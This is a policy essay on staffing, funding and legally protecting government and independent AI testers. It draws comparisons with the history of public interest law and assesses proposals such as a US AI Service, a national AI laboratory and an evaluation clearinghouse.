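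Whether this money creates a conflict of interest depends largely on when the donors sell their shares. Suppose a foundation holds $2 billion of Anthropic shares and pays the salary of a fellow who advises a Senate committee. If the committee passes a strict bill and the shares fall 5%, the foundation loses $100 million. If it had sold the shares first, it would lose nothing, and its wealth would be more like the cough medicine fortune that paid for conservative law centers. The listing makes selling much easier, but it won't end the donors' loyalty to a company they built or their friendships with the people who still run it.

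## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight, and which do not?

Public interest law succeeded for several reasons. The Ford Foundation supplied money, the civil rights movement supplied a method, and Congress passed environmental laws that let citizens sue polluters. One case can't show which of these mattered most. If funders copy the fellowships for AI oversight, they may not get the same results, because the fellowships may have worked only because of the lawsuits.

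The two weaker cases provide a little evidence. The early conservative centers had licensed lawyers, tax exemptions and the same courts, yet critics on their own side thought they achieved little in their first decade, so access to the courts was evidently not enough. Public interest technology had Ford's money and plenty of interested students, but few jobs to offer them and no way to make an agency respond. The three cases differ in dozens of ways, so they can't prove much more than this.

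The definition of success also matters. Public interest law grew and lasted, but most poor Americans with a civil legal problem still have no lawyer. A government could similarly hire hundreds of AI testers and still miss a dangerous model.

### What a lawyer has that an AI tester lacks

Suppose a legal aid lawyer thinks a landlord is evicting tenants illegally, and a government tester thinks a company's new AI model would help someone make a nerve agent. The lawyer can sue without the landlord's permission. The landlord has to answer the lawsuit or lose by default, the court can make him hand over documents, and eventually a judge has to rule.

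An outside tester first needs access to the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually give outside assessors access to private information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when the tests happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes the results. A tester doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, but that doesn't help with unreleased ones. Nobody has to reply to her report. The European AI Office comes closest to having a court's powers, since it can demand documents and restrict a model's sale.

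A law license shows employers that someone is qualified, and the law generally requires one to represent other people in court. Singapore has copied the first of these functions for AI testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* offers formal recognition and introductions to customers to firms that test generative AI applications, but it does not accredit individuals. Accreditation would create many more jobs if the law also required AI companies to hire an accredited tester, as it requires public companies to hire an auditor.

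Lawyers also have a duty to their clients that an employer can't cancel. When the government's contract for representing immigrant children expired, the children's lawyers still had to represent them. A government AI tester's only client is the government. If her superiors suppress a finding, federal whistleblower law generally protects her when she reveals a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but not when she publishes classified results.

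An AI tester's work also goes out of date faster than a lawyer's. Lawyers still cite *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 ruling on welfare hearings, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The tester's skills last longer than her results, but after two years away from the newest models she will have a lot to relearn.

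Testers have one advantage over lawyers. If two teams disagree about whether a model can do something dangerous, a third team with access to the model can repeat the test.

### Clinics and fellowships

Law school clinics worked because students served real clients under the supervision of experienced lawyers, and because nearly every future lawyer attended law school. An AI testing clinic could also find clients. For example, a state attorney general might want to know whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, and students could test the public version without special access.

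Such a clinic would also suit the American testing center, which looks for published research and experience with generative AI rather than a degree. Students who published their tests could graduate with some of both.

The hard part would be finding supervisors. CLEPR, which spread the law clinics, could draw on a large legal profession. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that people who answered the Commerce Department's request for comments on AI accountability said too few workers were able to evaluate AI systems. A university would be competing with the companies for those workers.

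Fellowships worked for lawyers when there was a job at the end. By 1980, fellows could look for jobs at federally funded legal aid offices. AI fellows have fewer places to go. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, counts only 20 to 30 full-time staff at the American testing center. If the center had 30 posts and people stayed for four years, it would have seven or eight vacancies a year. If a fellowship trained 20 testers a year, most of them would have to find work elsewhere.

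There seems to be no shortage of interest. The US Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for about 1,000 places. Many of the people who responded may not be qualified, and expressing interest takes little effort, but funders should probably worry more about permanent posts than about recruitment campaigns.

A new administration can quickly undo even a successful hiring drive. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, reports that many of the 200 or more experts hired under President Biden were still on probation when he left office, which made them easy to dismiss. The new administration also cut whole teams, including the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. Langevin says it is now hard to tell how much of that talent remains in government.

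Short terms cause problems even without a hostile president. 18F, the government's technology consultancy, at first hired most of its staff for no more than four years. By 2019 it had begun offering some people up to eight because it found the turnover so expensive. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns that borrowing experts can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders unless the regulator retains their knowledge. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for each fellow to overlap with her successor for a few months.

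### Pay and student loans

Loan forgiveness helps lawyers because they often have large debts and modest salaries. One lawyer owed $160,000 and repaid $48,000 before the government forgave the rest. Ignoring interest, forgiveness was worth $112,000 to her over ten years, or $11,200 a year.

AI testers give up far more than that. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, while most federal employees can't earn more than $195,200. The same loan forgiveness would cover less than 4% of that gap of more than $300,000 a year. Senior researchers give up even more, because they earn at least five times the government's usual limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

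Governments therefore need to pay a few people more and offer something that companies don't. AISI, the British testing body, has hired well without matching the companies' pay, partly because its staff can test several companies' unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many leading researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay so that they can choose and publish their own research. A testing center gives up one of its few advantages as an employer if it doesn't publish, and ABC News reported in November that the American one doesn't.

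### What happens if the largest funder leaves?

Suppose a non-profit with 50 staff tests AI models for governments. It costs $10 million a year to run, or $200,000 per staff member, and has $5 million in reserve. Then its largest funder withdraws. The table compares the effects if that funder supplied 80% of the non-profit's income and if it supplied 43%, which is about the share of the law centers' income that came from all foundations combined in 1975.

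| | Funder supplied 80% | Funder supplied 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Income left each year | $2 million | $5.7 million |
| Posts this would pay for | 10 | 28 |
| Yearly shortfall with all 50 staff | $8 million | $4.3 million |
| How long the reserve would cover it | 7.5 months | 14 months |

If finding a new funder took a year, the program that lost 43% could keep all its staff while it looked. The one that lost 80% would have $7 million for the year, including its reserve, so it could afford only 35 people even if it dismissed the other 15 immediately. It would then start the following year with no reserve.

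These figures are too optimistic for AI testing, because some costs don't fall when people leave. If computers and secure offices take $2 million of the budget, $160,000 is left for each post. If the program then lost 80% of its income, it could pay for the computers and offices but no staff. If it lost 43%, it could keep 23 people.

Having several funders helps only if they don't all stop giving at once. Marian Wright Edelman could raise money from foundations with different interests and sources of wealth. Many of the largest AI safety donors have owned shares in AI developers, so a fall in the industry's value could leave several of them with less to give at the same time.

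Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently run fund with rules about who qualifies as an assessor. This would let competing companies pay for assessments without each choosing its own assessor. But the assessors would depend on the fund, and whoever wrote its rules could exclude assessors they found difficult.

An endowment offers more protection. A program would need a $250 million endowment to spend $10 million a year at a 4% annual rate. That sum would once have been unrealistic for this field, but it is less than 2% of the $14 billion that an Anthropic founder with 1% of the company would have pledged to charity at its first-day valuation. The donor would have to give up control, and the program would have to sell the shares so that its income didn't depend on the company it tests.

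Private money can't solve the problem as easily for government staff. American law generally forbids outsiders to supplement a federal official's salary, and an agency usually can't save unspent funds for a bad year. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a proposed non-profit foundation that would raise private money for fellowships at NIST, the agency that houses the American testing center. The Federation doubts that the foundation could support technical work on the scale required.

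### Fixed terms and a duty to publish

A fixed term protects an official only if the president can't dismiss her before it ends. The Supreme Court made that protection much harder to provide in June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop a president from removing Federal Trade Commissioners without cause.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably applies to other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's distinct history. The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly remove lower officials whom a department head appoints. The Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning may also affect job protections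 for ordinary civil servants.

The Court associated executive power with carrying out Congress's instructions "against private parties," so the director of a testing center that can't give companies orders might have a better claim than a trade commissioner to protection from being fired by the president. But if Congress gives the testers power to demand models and block their release, it probably loses much of its power to protect their director. Britain could avoid this problem because Parliament can write a fixed term into law.

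A duty to publish may be easier to defend in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules from Congress about the procedures agencies must follow. Congress could require a public summary of every test within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that private auditors could publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

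Publication worked for the law centers because judges usually rule in public, and an agency that loses can't hide the decision. A testing law would need a way to force the release of late reports. If citizens or journalists could sue for them, the testers would gain some of the leverage lawyers have.

A president could still try to classify the results. Companies might also stop sharing unreleased models if they knew a bad result would become public. A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a legal requirement to submit models for testing, but that requirement would bring back the problem with the director's job.

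### Somewhere else to work

Public interest lawyers who lose or leave a government job can move to a non-profit, a law school or a private firm without changing profession, which makes it easier for them to refuse an improper order. AI testers have some similar options, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study AI models outside government. But many outside testers need AI companies' cooperation, and some need their fees. Commenters to NTIA worried that auditors could be captured by the companies that hire them.

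The evidence on officials who expect to join industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Both findings could be true, since a company may want a regulator to be tough while she is building a reputation but friendly once she is looking for a job.

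Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing. Von Knebel warns that such rules can put off good recruits. The size of this effect depends on what other jobs are available. A tester who can't join a company for a year may be content to work at a university in the meantime, but if there are no such jobs she may lose a year's income. Funding more outside employers would make stricter rules easier to accept.

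### Proposals for a protected AI service

In 2023 Sitaraman and Eyre, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service that would advise agencies on using AI and on applying existing laws to it. They modeled the service on the US Digital Service and drafted an executive order to create it. They also wanted Congress to establish a US Technology Administration to bring together the government's scattered technology teams.

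Several more recent proposals address some of the same problems. Mahmood, writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, would write the existing testing center into law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. Under a Federation of American Scientists proposal, an outside organization would run a new laboratory for the Commerce Department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. A separate Federation memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would have a federal body approve private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to those companies.

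| Proposal | Employer | Help with hiring | What could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Service | White House budget office | Faster hiring, mostly for up to four years | A new executive order |
| Stronger testing center | Commerce Department | Extra pay for a few experts | A hostile director, or budget cuts |
| National AI Laboratory | Outside operator | Freedom from federal pay limits | Loss of Commerce Department money |
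| Evaluation clearinghouse | Private auditors | Salaries paid from industry fees | Companies opting out |

The Vanderbilt AI service would be the quickest option to set up, but also the easiest to lose. It is modeled on the US Digital Service, which President Trump took over by executive order in 2025. The draft order also has the president appoint the director, and it lets staff comment on regulatory policy only through "neutral technical guidance" that a regulator has requested. Sitaraman and Eyre wanted to prevent people from industry from steering policy, but under this rule a tester who noticed a danger would apparently have to wait for a regulator to ask about it.

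The proposed Technology Administration would be harder to abolish, since Congress would create it. Its proponents argue that one visible agency is easier to hold accountable than many small teams. It would also be easier to control for a president, who would need to choose only one administrator.

Mulligan and Bamberger prefer to put technical staff in the agencies that already know each subject. Their example is a 2024 health department rule that required hospitals and insurers to look for discrimination in the AI tools they used. Health officials can judge what counts as fair treatment of patients better than a general AI agency could. A president would also find it harder to replace technologists spread across thirty agencies than technologists in a single agency. But a health agency probably can't justify a laboratory for testing new models, and its one or two technologists might be as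 isolated as those in small non-profits.

Mahmood says a law would protect the testing center from political turnover. He also wants that law to forbid diversity, equity and inclusion work, and he objects to a 2024 instruction to test models for discrimination. Congress similarly barred federally funded legal aid lawyers from working on contentious subjects. A tester who couldn't examine a hiring model for racial bias would have a safer job but less freedom to report problems.

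Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would work well for an academic chemist, but an OpenAI engineer generally couldn't test OpenAI's models or a competitor's without a conflict-of-interest waiver.

The laboratory would help the most with pay. It could start with dozens of researchers and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year, though the Federation of American Scientists says recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up. Its staff would not work directly for the White House, but its money would still come through the Commerce Department. Legal aid offices were also private organizations, yet Congress controlled much of their work through their grants. The Federation of American Scientists itself notes complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged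 its laboratories.

The clearinghouse would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but joining is voluntary. If five companies paid equal fees, losing one would cut the clearinghouse's income by a fifth. Compulsory fees would prevent that, but von Knebel notes that the drug regulator's reliance on fees from drug companies has coincided with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals. This is a reason to have someone other than the fee-payers set the deadlines, though it doesn't prove that the fees caused the withdrawals.

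The AI Talent Act, a bill in Congress, takes a more modest approach. It would create teams inside agencies to improve recruiting, assessments and job announcements (Government Executive, *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent*, 2025). Better hiring would help bring people in, but it wouldn't protect them once they start work.

A broader objection is that all these plans give technologists too much influence. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) describes a task force that Congress set up to study a shared computing resource for AI researchers. The law required members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource but had only two paragraphs on the economic problem the resource was meant to solve.

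Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, agrees that government needs more technical staff. His objection applies more to people who write policy than to people who test models, but testers also need other kinds of knowledge. For example, a computer scientist can measure how often a model answers a question about nerve agents but needs a chemist to judge whether the answer would work.

### Will automated testing reduce the need for staff?

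AI systems can already write test questions, put them to a model thousands of times and grade the answers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so they can keep checking a system after its release.

Suppose testing a model takes 100 days of work. Running and grading the tests takes 70 days, and people spend the other 30 deciding what to test, investigating strange results and writing the report. If automation cuts the 70 days to seven, the whole job takes 37, and the same team can test 2.7 times as many models. But if companies release three times as many models and updates that need testing, the team will have more work than before. Speeding up the automated part further would save at most seven more days per model.

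Some of the work is also hard to delegate to AI. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose cover a company's models, security and safety decisions, so auditors would need to interview employees and read internal records. AI could help by summarizing documents that are too sensitive to share, but an auditor would still have to check whether the company had omitted anything. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level of assurance, but that this isn't yet feasible.

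Automation will probably reduce the number of people needed for each test, but not the total number of testers in the next few years. The remaining work will need more skill, because routine tasks are automated first. That would make it harder to train newcomers, who usually learn by doing routine tasks under supervision. A clinic or fellowship might have to pay beginners to repeat tests that a machine has already run, so that they learn to spot its mistakes.

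A testing center can also become dependent on the companies in a new way. If it uses one developer's AI to grade that developer's other models, it relies on the company for both the models and the means of testing them. Using several developers' systems and having people recheck a sample of the results would reduce the risk, but the center would need enough skilled staff to do the checking. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators become more dependent on the companies they oversee, so a government that cuts its testing staff because of automation could lose much of the benefit.
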